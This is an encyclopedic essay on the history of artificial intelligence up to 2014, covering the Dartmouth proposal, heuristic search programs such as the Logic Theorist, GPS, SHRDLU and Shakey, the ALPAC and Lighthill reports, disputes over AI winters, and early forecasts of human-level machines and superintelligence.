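# The history of artificial intelligence to 2014 and expectations of superintelligence

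## The periods of AI research and the terms of the forecasts

Artificial intelligence (AI) is research into making machines do things for which people need intelligence, such as reasoning, learning, using language and recognising objects. The name dates from 1955, and historians usually treat a workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in the summer of 1956 as the start of the field. Some of its founders expected machines to match humans within a few decades. By 2014 that had not happened, and researchers and philosophers were still asking when it would and whether machines would then far surpass humans.

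The predicted wait for machines with general human intelligence changed little between the 1940s and the early 2010s. Bostrom (2014) wrote in *Superintelligence* that forecasters in the 1940s often placed such machines some twenty years ahead, and that the expected date had since moved back by a year every year. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a poll of AI researchers and theorists from 2012 and 2013. The median date by which respondents gave such a machine a 50% chance of existing was 2040, less than three decades away. Yet AI methods had changed almost completely. Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s mostly wrote rules for manipulating symbols, while the most closely watched work of 2014 was deep learning, which trains large networks on examples. The forecasts hardly seem to have depended on the methods available, though one would expect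 them to.

However, the forecasts that human-level machines were "a few decades away" come mainly from an early group of optimists and a much later group of forecasters, with few in between. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, went back to the original predictions and found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term possibility. The collection of published forecasts he examined has only three from 1971 to 1992.

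### The Dartmouth proposal

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), the field's founding document, was a request dated 31 August for funding so that ten men could spend two months on the subject the following summer. John McCarthy was an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth. Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard, had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets. Their colleagues were Nathaniel Rochester, who managed information research at IBM and had helped design its 701 computer, and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had developed the statistical theory of information.

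The Dartmouth proposal rested on the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe learning and every other feature of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to simulate it. The conjecture claims only that this is possible and sets no date, so someone could accept it and still think the description would take a thousand years. It also fits writing rules better than training a network on examples. A programmer who writes rules needs an exact description of the skill, whereas a network that learns from examples needs an exact learning procedure but no description of the skill. The methods of 2014 arguably bypassed the conjecture more than they confirmed it.

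The four hoped to find out how machines could use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems then reserved for people, and improve themselves. They listed seven topics: automatic computers, the use of language, "neuron nets", the theory of the size of a calculation, self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creativity. They thought that existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but that the major obstacle was people's inability to write programs that took full advantage of the machines they had. If they were right, a forecaster who looks only at the growth of computing power is measuring the smaller obstacle. They also saw that trying every possible answer in turn is inefficient, a problem that badly troubled the first programs. They said little about self-improvement, only that a truly intelligent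 machine would probably engage in it and that the schemes for it deserved study.

The Dartmouth proposal promised less than its reputation suggests. It said that in one summer a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of the problems it listed, which is far less than building a thinking machine. McCarthy hoped for more. Judith Hertog, in the *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine*, quotes him as hoping to have a model of such a machine by summer 1956 that was "fairly close to the stage of programming in a computer". By her account, the Rockefeller Foundation paid half of the $14,000 that the group wanted. The workshop lasted six weeks according to Bostrom and eight according to Hertog.

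*AI prediction case study 1* analyses the proposal as a forecast and classes it as a plan that drew on expert judgement and the outside view (the record of similar cases). It also warns about hindsight, since people readily convince themselves that the past could only have gone as it did. Four accomplished scientists were not foolish, by the standards of 1955, to expect progress from a summer's concentrated work.

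### Six periods of research

The table below mainly covers three kinds of system. Symbolic AI programs manipulate explicit symbols using rules that people have written. An expert system is a symbolic program that draws conclusions from rules obtained from specialists in one field. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and training on examples adjusts the strength of the connections between them. An "AI winter" is a period in which funding for AI and belief in it fell after researchers failed to keep their promises.

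| Period | Leading method | Prevailing mood |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–73 | Symbolic AI, chiefly search guided by rules of thumb | Confidence; some founders expect human-level machines within decades |
| 1973–80 | Symbolic AI, with more weight on stored knowledge | Caution about general intelligence; some large funders withdraw |
| 1980–87 | Expert systems | Commercial excitement about narrow products |
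| 1987–93 | Expert systems in decline; neural networks and probabilistic models gain ground | Disappointment; an AI winter |
| 1993–2011 | Statistical methods and machine learning | Practical success, with little appetite for grand claims |
| 2012–14 | Deep learning | Fast-rising interest and investment |

Historians disagree about when the periods of AI research began and ended. The Wikipedia article *AI winter* lists two major winters, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993, and many popular accounts use similar dates. Muehlhauser compared the standard histories and found much less agreement. In their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig date "early enthusiasm" from 1952 to 1969 and an overlapping period, "a dose of reality", from 1966 to 1973. Nils Nilsson, who worked in the field throughout, remembers roughly 1975 to 1985 as boom years, a period that includes most of the supposed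 first winter.

The historian Thomas Haigh denies that the first winter happened. In his December 2023 column in Communications of the ACM, *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, he notes that the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978. He allows that the few famous laboratories that depended on military contracts may have suffered in those years. Membership also measures interest in the subject, and many people can join a field while its senior figures quietly stop expecting early success, so the growth is compatible with the loss of confidence that Muehlhauser describes.

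The end of the later winter is just as uncertain. Bostrom describes it as thawing gradually by the 1990s. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a slump of two decades. His *Between the Booms*, in the same magazine, reports that combined attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. The year 1993 in the table is a weak convention.

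These disputes bear on the argument that AI moves in cycles of hype and collapse and that the next wave of hope will go the same way. That argument depends on there having been several similar cycles. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about commercially useful expert systems and hardly about human-level machines. If he is right, the period up to about 1973 is the only one before 2012 in which prominent researchers widely expected human-level machines soon and turned out to be wrong. That failure is worth remembering, but a single case is weak evidence of a recurring pattern.

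### Levels of machine intelligence

*Narrow AI* is a system that performs well in only one limited domain. Bostrom judged in 2014 that essentially every system then in use was narrow. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a machine that can learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains, as people can; Bostrom counts common sense as part of it. *Human-level machine intelligence* is a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. This definition comes from Müller and Bostrom, who used the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) in their questionnaire because experts tend to resist talk of a "human level". In his book, Bostrom keeps the definition and the abbreviation but changes "high-level" to "human-level". He defines *superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of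 interest.

AGI and human-level machine intelligence are different concepts, though many writers conflate them. AGI requires breadth and the capacity to learn, while the professions test for human-level machine intelligence measures only results. Under a literal reading of the test, a machine containing thousands of specialised programs, one for each profession, would pass even if it could never learn a new profession. Müller and Bostrom conceded that they had not specified whether "most professions" meant most of the occupations on a list or the occupations that most working people have. One expert replied that he or she could not say what a "typical human" was.

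Definitions of superintelligence also vary. The questionnaire described machine intelligence that greatly surpasses every human in most professions, a looser condition than Bostrom's "virtually all domains". Forecasters who give different dates may therefore be using different definitions.

Success at one level does not necessarily bring the next within reach, and chess is the best-known example. Bostrom quotes several experts of the late 1950s who held that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". Their view was reasonable, because people who play chess well appear to form abstract concepts, plan flexibly and guess at what their opponent is thinking. A machine that played as well would presumably need the same abilities, which would be useful for other tasks.

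In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. According to Distillations' *Thinking Machines*, a popular history, engineers gave the computer a guide to opening moves and a system for rating positions that drew on a grandmaster's knowledge, and it examined some 200 million possible moves a second. None of this would have helped it identify a face in a photograph. Haigh remarks in Communications of the ACM's *Conjoined Twins* that the methods of strong chess programs are alien to anything that plausibly goes on in a human mind.

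The mistake was to assume that any good chess player must play the way people do. A special-purpose algorithm on fast hardware could achieve the same result without the general abilities. There was a hint of this at the time. Muehlhauser cites a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck in which they note that some brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and some brilliant people play mediocre chess.

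*Thinking Machines* nonetheless presents narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence as three levels, each a step towards the next. This is too simple, because Deep Blue was both narrow and superhuman. Parts of narrow systems may well be useful in a general one, as Bostrom suggests of classifiers, planners and search algorithms, but this has to be shown for each part. The step beyond human level also needs its own argument, because a machine that matches a typical worker in most professions would not necessarily outdo the best scientists in theirs. The usual argument is that machines would improve the design of machines, causing a rapid rise in machine intelligence called an intelligence explosion.

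### When, and how soon after

A forecast of superintelligence therefore has to estimate both when machines will reach the human level and how long they will then take to pass it. A person can be cautious about one and bold about the other, as Bostrom was. He thought the experts in the poll had put too little probability on late dates for human-level machines, but he gave a higher probability than they did to superintelligence following soon afterwards. By Bostrom's account, many of the founders of AI, by contrast, believed that human-level machines were close but mostly never considered what might come next.

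Müller and Bostrom asked separately when human-level machine intelligence would arrive and how soon superintelligence would follow. Among respondents from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors, the median date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050. Assuming that such a machine exists at some point, the group's median estimates for superintelligence were a 5% chance within two years of it and a 50% chance within thirty. Someone who accepted both 50% estimates, and thought the delay did not depend on the date of arrival, would have to give superintelligence at least a 25% chance by 2080 (0.5 × 0.5).

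### How to read a timeline forecast

A timeline forecast states when a given level of machine intelligence will arrive, either as a single date or as probabilities by date. Around 2011, an interviewer asked Nilsson about human-level machines, and he gave a 10% chance that they would arrive by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. These percentages are cumulative, so he put 40% on arrival between 2030 and 2050, 40% on arrival between 2050 and 2100, and 10% on a later date or never.

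| Arrival of human-level machine intelligence | Nilsson's probability |
|---|---|
| By 2030 | 10% |
| 2031–2050 | 40% |
| 2051–2100 | 40% |
| After 2100, or never | 10% |

Nilsson's 50% date of 2050 meant that he thought a machine was as likely to arrive before then as to arrive later or not at all. He spread the later half of the probability over a much longer period, and arrival in either 2035 or 2090 would have been consistent with his forecast. The 50% date is the one people quote, often as though the forecaster had predicted the event for that year.

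Such a forecast also carries conditions. Müller and Bostrom told their respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption", so the resulting probabilities are too high as plain predictions for anyone who thinks a world war or an economic collapse is a serious possibility. Respondents could tick "never" instead of giving a year. For the 90% date, 28 of the 170 did so, which means that they saw more than a 10% chance that human-level machines would never exist, not that they thought such machines impossible. Only seven ticked "never" for the 50% date.

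Probabilities of this sort change as time passes, even if the forecaster learns only that the machine has not yet arrived. Nilsson gave a 10% chance of arrival by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. If 2030 passed without the machine, his chance of arrival by 2050 would become 40 parts in the remaining 90, or about 44%, and his even-odds date would move past 2050.

A predicted date that keeps receding does not by itself show that the forecaster reasoned badly. Someone who believes every year that there is a 3.5% chance of success in the next twelve months will always put the date by which success is as likely as not about twenty years ahead, in 1956 as in 2014, and will be consistent in doing so. The belief would still have come under strain, since it implies only about a one in eight chance of getting from 1956 to 2014 without success, but that chance is not negligible. Most of the early optimists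 gave a single date or a vague phrase, with no probabilities attached, so nobody can now tell whether they held a steady belief of this kind or were simply wrong about how much work remained.

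## Programs that searched and reasoned with symbols, 1956–1973

The optimists of the 1950s and 1960s could point to working programs that proved theorems, solved puzzles and eventually followed commands in English. Most of these programs worked by searching through possibilities, and the way they searched helps to explain why impressive demonstrations came early and larger successes were slow to follow.

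### Heuristic search

To make a machine search for a solution, a programmer describes the problem as a set of states, such as the possible positions of the pieces in a puzzle, and a set of operators, which are the permitted moves from one state to another. The programmer also supplies a goal test, which checks whether a state is a solution, and a heuristic, which is a rule of thumb for choosing what to try next. The program applies the operators to its starting state, tests the results, follows the one the heuristic rates highest, and repeats. If it reaches a dead end, it goes back to an earlier state and tries another move.

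The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), a British review of AI printed with comments from other scientists, includes an example of a heuristic from Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist. His rule was that to travel from Cambridge to Edinburgh, you should first go to London. London is south of Cambridge and Edinburgh is far to the north, so a program that always moved closer to its destination would never consider this route. The rule usually works because its author knew something about British transport. Needham added that such rules are guesses and sometimes fail.

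In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw applied heuristic search to logic in the Logic Theorist program. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, Newell and Simon issued their first report on it, *The Logic Theory Machine*, on 15 June, the same summer as the Dartmouth workshop. They contrasted the program's heuristics, which resembled the way people solve problems, with the systematic algorithms that computers usually ran.

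The program looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. It started from five axioms, one of which is that "A or A" implies A. Replacing A with "not-p" shows that "not-p or not-p" implies "not-p". The book defines "p implies q" as shorthand for "not-p or q", so "not-p or not-p" is the same as "p implies not-p". The result is the theorem that if p implies its own negation, then p is false. For harder theorems the program worked backwards. To prove B, it looked for an established result of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A.

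The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, and its proof of theorem 2.85 was better than its inventors had expected. The team published these results in *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957). The program failed on the other 14 theorems, and it did not have to decide which theorems were worth proving, as a mathematician does. History of Information therefore overstates its ability in saying that it proved theorems as well as a talented mathematician. But the program did refute the claim that computers could only handle numbers.

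Newell and Simon (1958), in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, described a more ambitious successor, the General Problem Solver (GPS). Its main heuristic was means–ends analysis. The program compared its current state with the goal, picked out a difference, and chose an operator that reduced differences of that kind. If the operator could not be applied to the current state, making it applicable became a new subgoal, which GPS approached in the same way.

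*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces a run of the method on a small logic problem whose goal is the expression "(Q or P) and R".

| Current expression | Difference from the goal | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| R and (if not P, then Q) | The two halves are in the wrong order | Swap the halves |
| (If not P, then Q) and R | The left half has "if … then" where the goal has "or" | Rewrite the left half as "P or Q" |
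| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | Swap P and Q |
| (Q or P) and R | None | Stop |

Before the second operation, GPS tried a different rule but dropped it, because using it would have meant first solving a subproblem no easier than the current one. Such a heuristic saves work by letting the program abandon a whole branch without exploring it.

GPS was general in the sense that Newell and Simon had separated the method from the subject matter. The same program could also solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs, according to a textbook extract from Taylor & Francis. Somebody still had to describe each new problem as states and operators and specify which operators reduced which differences. This is easy for a logic exercise, but it is most of the work when the problem is running a business or diagnosing an illness.

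### The combinatorial explosion

GPS did not scale up to harder problems. According to the same extract, the cause was the combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. Bostrom illustrates it with proofs in a system that has five axioms and one rule of inference. If there are five choices at each line, a five-line proof has 5⁵, or 3,125, candidates, and a computer can check them all. A fifty-line proof is ten times as long but has 5⁵⁰, or about 8.9 × 10³⁴, candidates, nearly 3 × 10³¹ times as many.

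Faster computers help very little with this. Each additional line multiplies the work by five, so a machine a thousand times as fast can search proofs only about four lines longer in the same time. Heuristics help far more. The table below shows the effect of a heuristic that safely rules out two or three of the five choices at every line, on a computer that checks a billion candidates a second.

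| Choices left at each line | Candidates, 5 lines | Candidates, 50 lines | Time to check the 50-line candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,125 | 8.9 × 10³⁴ | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ years |
| 3 | 243 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 23 million years |
| 2 | 32 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |

The growth is still exponential in the last row, so finding a proof of 100 lines would again be infeasible. A heuristic can also discard a correct proof. If there is only one correct proof and the heuristic keeps the correct choice 95% of the time, independently at each line, it keeps all fifty lines of the proof only about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰).

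Subgoals can shorten the search even more. Someone who knew nine intermediate results on the way to the theorem could replace the fifty-line search with ten searches of five lines each, or 31,250 candidates in all. This explains much of the appeal of means–ends analysis. But finding the right intermediate results is difficult because it takes knowledge of the subject.

Sir James Lighthill, the mathematician who wrote the main survey in the British review, thought that AI researchers had failed to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, denied this in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He replied that the field had known about the problem from the beginning and that a heuristic, as researchers normally used the word, was a device for reducing it. The Dartmouth proposal supports him, since it had already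 described trying every possible answer as inefficient. But McCarthy conceded that some people had briefly expected too much of general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems. It was surprising how little could be done about the explosion without specialised knowledge.

Heuristics did not transfer between domains because most of their power came from facts about one domain. A chess program of the period scored positions with a formula that weighed many features of the board, and its programmers took the features and weights from human experience of the game. Such a formula is useless for proving theorems. McCarthy pointed out that later chess programs depended even more on their procedures for choosing which lines of play to examine, because most of their errors came from not examining the right line. These procedures also relied on knowledge of chess.

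Some results did carry over from one kind of problem to another. Needham mentioned a theorem by Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael that applies to any search for a shortest path, whether on a road map or in a sliding puzzle. If the heuristic never overestimates the distance still to go, a certain way of ordering the search is guaranteed to find the shortest path. But a person had to supply the heuristic for each new kind of problem. Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist who defended AI in the *Lighthill Report*, acknowledged that no one could yet see how to make a program create its own heuristics.

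### SHRDLU and Shakey

Researchers could limit the explosion by restricting a program to a small domain, which Bostrom calls a "microworld". He says that when sceptics claimed no machine could ever do some particular thing, researchers answered with a program that did it in miniature. This is a fair way to refute a claim of impossibility, but it gives little indication of how much work the full-sized version will take.

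SHRDLU was the most admired of these programs. Terry Winograd wrote it for his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It dates from about 1970 or 1971, since Lighthill, writing in July 1972, noted that Winograd's thesis had appeared less than two years before. Bostrom's date of the mid-1970s is several years too late.

A user typed English sentences, and SHRDLU moved simulated blocks on a simulated table. According to Lighthill, it queried ambiguous or impossible commands and could answer questions about the present and earlier arrangements of the blocks. It did this by combining grammar with knowledge of its world. In the instruction "put the pyramid on the block in the box", for example, "in the box" may describe where the block is or where the pyramid should go. Grammar alone cannot show which is meant, but a program with a complete record of the table can check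 whether the box contains a block.

Winograd had removed nearly everything that makes the physical world difficult. SHRDLU had no camera or real arm, so it never had to recognise a block in poor light or deal with one that slipped, and it had a complete and correct description of everything in its world. Even so, Lighthill observed that a large computer and very sophisticated programming were only just enough for a slow conversation about the blocks. He expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend these methods to a much wider world. Sutherland replied that Winograd had built on ten years of earlier research and that others had made considerable progress since. The research could have been advancing quickly, as Sutherland suggested, and still have been a very long way from ordinary conversation.

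Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, was in use by 1970. It perceived its surroundings and used logical reasoning to plan its movements. Unlike SHRDLU, it had to cope with real objects, so its designers simplified the task by having it work in prepared rooms among large, plain blocks. Lighthill reported that even against a plain background, robots of the time needed discouraging amounts of computer time to tell apart everyday objects of clearly different shapes.

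The press greatly exaggerated what Shakey could do. In a 1970 *Life* magazine article that Muehlhauser examined, Brad Darrach wrote that with the right equipment the robot could travel about the moon for months without direction from the earth. The historian Daniel Crevier later wrote that Shakey could barely negotiate straight corridors. Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that the team was changing computers during Darrach's visit and never showed him a demonstration.

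Sutherland gave a good reason for building such robots despite their poor performance. People who type a description of a scene into a computer have already done a great deal of interpretation, usually without noticing. Researchers discovered how messy visual information is only when they connected machines to cameras. A forecaster who had watched only SHRDLU would have missed this part of the problem.

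McCarthy criticized his own field for a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone programs a computer to do something new and publishes a paper announcing that it did it, often without a coherent account of how the program works. Without such an account, other researchers cannot tell whether the method would work on anything else, so even an impressive demonstration of this kind is weak evidence for a forecast.

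### The ALPAC and Lighthill reports

Governments paid for much of this research, and official reviewers examined the results twice in these years. The first review, in 1966, covered machine translation. The US Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. According to Russell and Norvig's textbook, which Muehlhauser quotes, the US government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects.

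ALPAC's finding of "no immediate prospect" concerned only the near future and was compatible with success a few decades later. Needham, who had encountered computational linguistics in the 1950s, agreed that machine translation had been a technological failure but rejected the common view that it had been intellectually worthless. Translation researchers had already learned that a program cannot finish analysing a sentence's grammar before considering its meaning, which Sutherland presented as a recent insight of AI.

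Lighthill's review covered the whole field. The Science Research Council, the main funder of university science in Britain, was receiving more applications for AI research and wanted an outsider's opinion. Lighthill was a professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge, known for his work on fluids. He spent two months reading and consulting researchers, and finished his survey in July 1972. It was published early in 1973.

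Lighthill divided AI by its aims. He approved of advanced automation, which was meant to replace people in specific tasks, and of computer-based research on the nervous system, though he found the results of both disappointing. He was mostly critical of "building robots", his term for all work on machines or programs that imitate human abilities without doing a useful job. Its defenders justified it as a bridge between automation and the study of the brain, but he concluded that it had failed to connect them.

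His evidence was mostly that general-purpose programs had always disappointed on real problems. Programs did well when programmers had put in a great deal of human knowledge about one kind of problem, as with DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds. The best chess programs played like an experienced amateur at an English county club, and he considered the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech wholly wasted. He thought a general-purpose problem-solver was "as remote as ever".

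Respected scientists had written to Lighthill that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with knowledge on a human scale, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He agreed instead with those who thought it unrealistic to expect highly general learning systems with large stores of knowledge before the end of the century, and he was right. His forecasts about particular tasks were less accurate. He thought handwritten character recognition was "completely out of reach", but banks were using machines to read handwritten cheques by the late 1990s.

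According to the historical note published with the *Lighthill Report*, the report caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Russell and Norvig write that the government used it as the basis for ending support for AI research in all but two universities. A larger British programme came only after a review meeting in September 1982. Even Sutherland, who wanted more money for basic AI, thought that much of the British work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories. He advised against spending a sum such as £1 million immediately because there were too few first-class researchers to use it.

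AI researchers mainly objected that Lighthill had left out their actual subject. Sutherland and McCarthy both described it as the study of intelligent problem-solving in its own right, in animals, people or machines. Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of aerodynamics and which nobody would describe as a bridge between aircraft design and the flight of birds. Michie also complained that Lighthill had read the leading American researchers but not asked for their views.

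McCarthy's best reply was about an automatic landing system that Lighthill had praised for using conventional control engineering and landing more safely than a human pilot. McCarthy pointed out that the system had radio signals to give its exact position and a straight runway that others had guaranteed to be clear. A machine would need AI to land on an unmarked dirt strip that might have cows or potholes on it, and AI was not nearly ready. So conventional engineering had also succeeded by simplifying the world, which was acceptable in this case because airports can provide those simpler conditions.

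Nobody on either side of the exchange claimed to have a program that could acquire the knowledge it needed in an unfamiliar domain. They disagreed about whether general principles for building one existed and were worth looking for. Lighthill doubted it, and Needham thought there was not much to find. Sutherland answered that nobody could yet know how far good heuristics could limit the combinatorial explosion. This was a reasonable defence of research, but it did not support predictions of success by a particular date. McCarthy expected that some general scheme would eventually prove adequate, but he regretted that the inventors of GPS and of a later scheme, PLANNER, had been so sure of theirs that they published predictions of what computers would achieve and by when.

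### The dispute over a first AI winter

Russell and Norvig base their "dose of reality" on three events: the ALPAC report, the Lighthill report, and a 1969 book in which Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on simple neural networks. Each preceded a cut in funding for a particular line of research. Other histories add that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, reduced its AI spending around 1973. It is easy to combine these events into a story of a winter that hurt the whole field.

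In his history, which Muehlhauser quotes, Nilsson argued that the setbacks mainly hurt basic research. The Mansfield Amendment had required DARPA to favour projects with a military purpose. In his account, total funding from government and industry nevertheless held up through what he called the "boomtimes", because AI promised important applications. Haigh, who denies that there was a first winter, accepts in Communications of the ACM that AI faced prominent scepticism from the late 1960s. In his lecture slides, he adds that the 1970s were important for AI textbooks and for the subject's entry into the computer science curriculum.

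Much of the dispute is about what to count. Translation, neural networks and British basic research lost funding, but the field as a whole gained members and students and, if Nilsson is right, kept its funding. The case for a general fall in funding in the 1970s is therefore weak outside Britain.

There is better evidence for a fall in belief, at least about general intelligence. Danny Hillis, later a designer of parallel computers, visited MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974 and found it growing explosively. When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, and researchers were struggling to apply their methods to anything larger than the original demonstrations. They had learned more about how difficult the problem was, which is a better reason to postpone a forecast than a budget cut would be. The laboratory had stayed open and had not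 run out of money in the meantime.

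## Early forecasts of human-level machines and their critics

The researchers who grew cautious in the 1970s had to overcome the embarrassment of earlier bold forecasts. A handful of people had made nearly all of these forecasts, mostly between 1957 and 1970. Several are now best known in versions more extreme than the originals.

### From one program to all of intelligence

The optimists relied on an argument they seldom wrote out in full. They assumed that all intelligence rests on the same few principles, so a program that did something people had thought required intelligence, such as proving a theorem, must already contain some of them. They concluded that the rest of intelligence would need only more memory, more speed and better heuristics.

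The argument depends mostly on the claim about shared principles, which also explains the early faith in chess. According to the history by Feigenbaum and McCorduck that Muehlhauser quotes, the first AI researchers thought they could isolate those principles in chess as easily as anywhere else. An old view of the mind made this easier to believe. According to *Allen Newell* in This Could Be Important, a memoir of the field, the Logic Theorist and GPS worked well enough to confirm a belief as old as Aristotle that reasoning was the glory of human intelligence. If reasoning was the highest human ability, researchers who had already built a machine that could reason had presumably done the hardest part.

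Researchers also tended to assume that tasks that are hard for people would be hard for machines. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) points out that computers in the 1950s were already doing mathematics that only very able people could do. Nobody then had much reason to suspect that understanding an ordinary English sentence would be far harder for a computer.

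Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman stated the belief in general terms when they introduced their 1963 anthology, *Computers and Thought*. They placed existing programs at the low end of a continuum of intelligence and wrote that no one had produced evidence of an insurmountable hurdle along it. This was fair, but there was also no evidence that intelligence formed such a continuum.

The logician Hao Wang wrote a program that used no heuristics and proved 52 theorems in less than five minutes. The Logic Theorist had proved only 38 of them. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) called this the greatest achievement in mechanical theorem-proving. Wang's result should have caused more doubt than it did. If a systematic procedure quite unlike human thought could do better at the same task, success at the task could not show that a program had captured the principles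 of human thought.

### The forecasts and what became of them

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, made his forecast in a 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Herbert Simon presented the four best-known forecasts on 14 November 1957, in a talk at the banquet of an operations research conference in Pittsburgh. He had written the talk with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

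| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: after five minutes of questions, an average interrogator will have at most a 70% chance of telling machine from person | About 2000 | No program could do this by then |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | Did not happen by then |
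| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will write music to which critics grant considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | No agreed test |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: most theories in psychology will be computer programs or statements about programs | 1967 | Did not happen |
| Simon, 1960: machines will be capable of any work that a man can do | 1980 | Did not happen |
| Minsky, 1961: machines may surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime" | No fixed date | Had not happened when Minsky died in 2016 |
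| Minsky, 1967: the problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" within a generation | Roughly the 1990s | Did not happen |

Turing's forecast was the most modest. It required a machine to fool the interrogator three times in ten in a short conversation, which a machine could do without being able to hold any job. He assumed a computer that could store about a billion binary digits. Ordinary computers had that much storage by 2000, in time for his forecast, but programs that chat convincingly for five minutes came roughly two decades later, with large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text.

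Simon was much bolder, telling his audience that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and that create". He added that "in a visible future" they would be able to handle the same range of problems that people had applied their minds to. He gave no date, but the ten-year forecasts in the same talk suggest that he was thinking in decades. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reviewed the lecture and concluded that this future was still some distance away.

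In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that only "moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would give computers the additional problem-solving power they needed. Their own chess program was not yet fully debugged, and in October 1960 it lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. One chess expert, quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, recalled reading the articles about the program and laughing at the forecast because he "knew too much about chess", which in this case was a better guide than expertise in computers.

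The theorem forecast shows how easily an onlooker could mistake a small success for a large one. A geometry program by Herbert Gelernter proved, without drawing any extra lines, that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. W. Ross Ashby, a leading figure in cybernetics, wrote that the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had missed this proof. Dreyfus found it credited to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. Gelernter wrote in 1960 that almost no expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they were not doing so by 1963.

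In 1960 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". The line is usually quoted without its context. In the same passage he used the economic doctrine of comparative advantage to forecast which jobs people would still have in 1980. If one machine can replace either ten clerks or two drivers of earth-moving equipment, and machines are scarce, it is more profitable to use them in the office and leave the digging to people, even though the machine is better at both. Simon expected people to keep work in rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services.

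Muehlhauser concludes that it is unclear whether Simon was thinking of anything like human-level machine intelligence. The passage refutes the popular notion that Simon expected machines to take everyone's job by 1980. It does less to qualify his technical claim, because comparative advantage would leave people some work even if machines could do all of it. Read literally, that claim was a mistaken prediction of what machines would be able to do.

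In 1961 Marvin Minsky said only that machines "may" surpass people, which no outcome could have contradicted. By 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines. This forecast of something close to human-level machine intelligence proved wrong.

The most striking forecast attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In the 1970 *Life* article that exaggerated Shakey's abilities, Darrach quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "three to eight years", and expecting it to educate itself to genius level within months after that. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal, though Muehlhauser knew of no surviving copy. Raphael also said many of the quotations in the article were imaginary or out of context. The article also misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

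Minsky's own account of his past views is not entirely reliable either. In an interview published in 1997, he said that he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser could find no record of Minsky endorsing this range before 1981, long after the optimism had faded. It is safest to discard the *Life* quotation and rely on what Minsky published in 1967.

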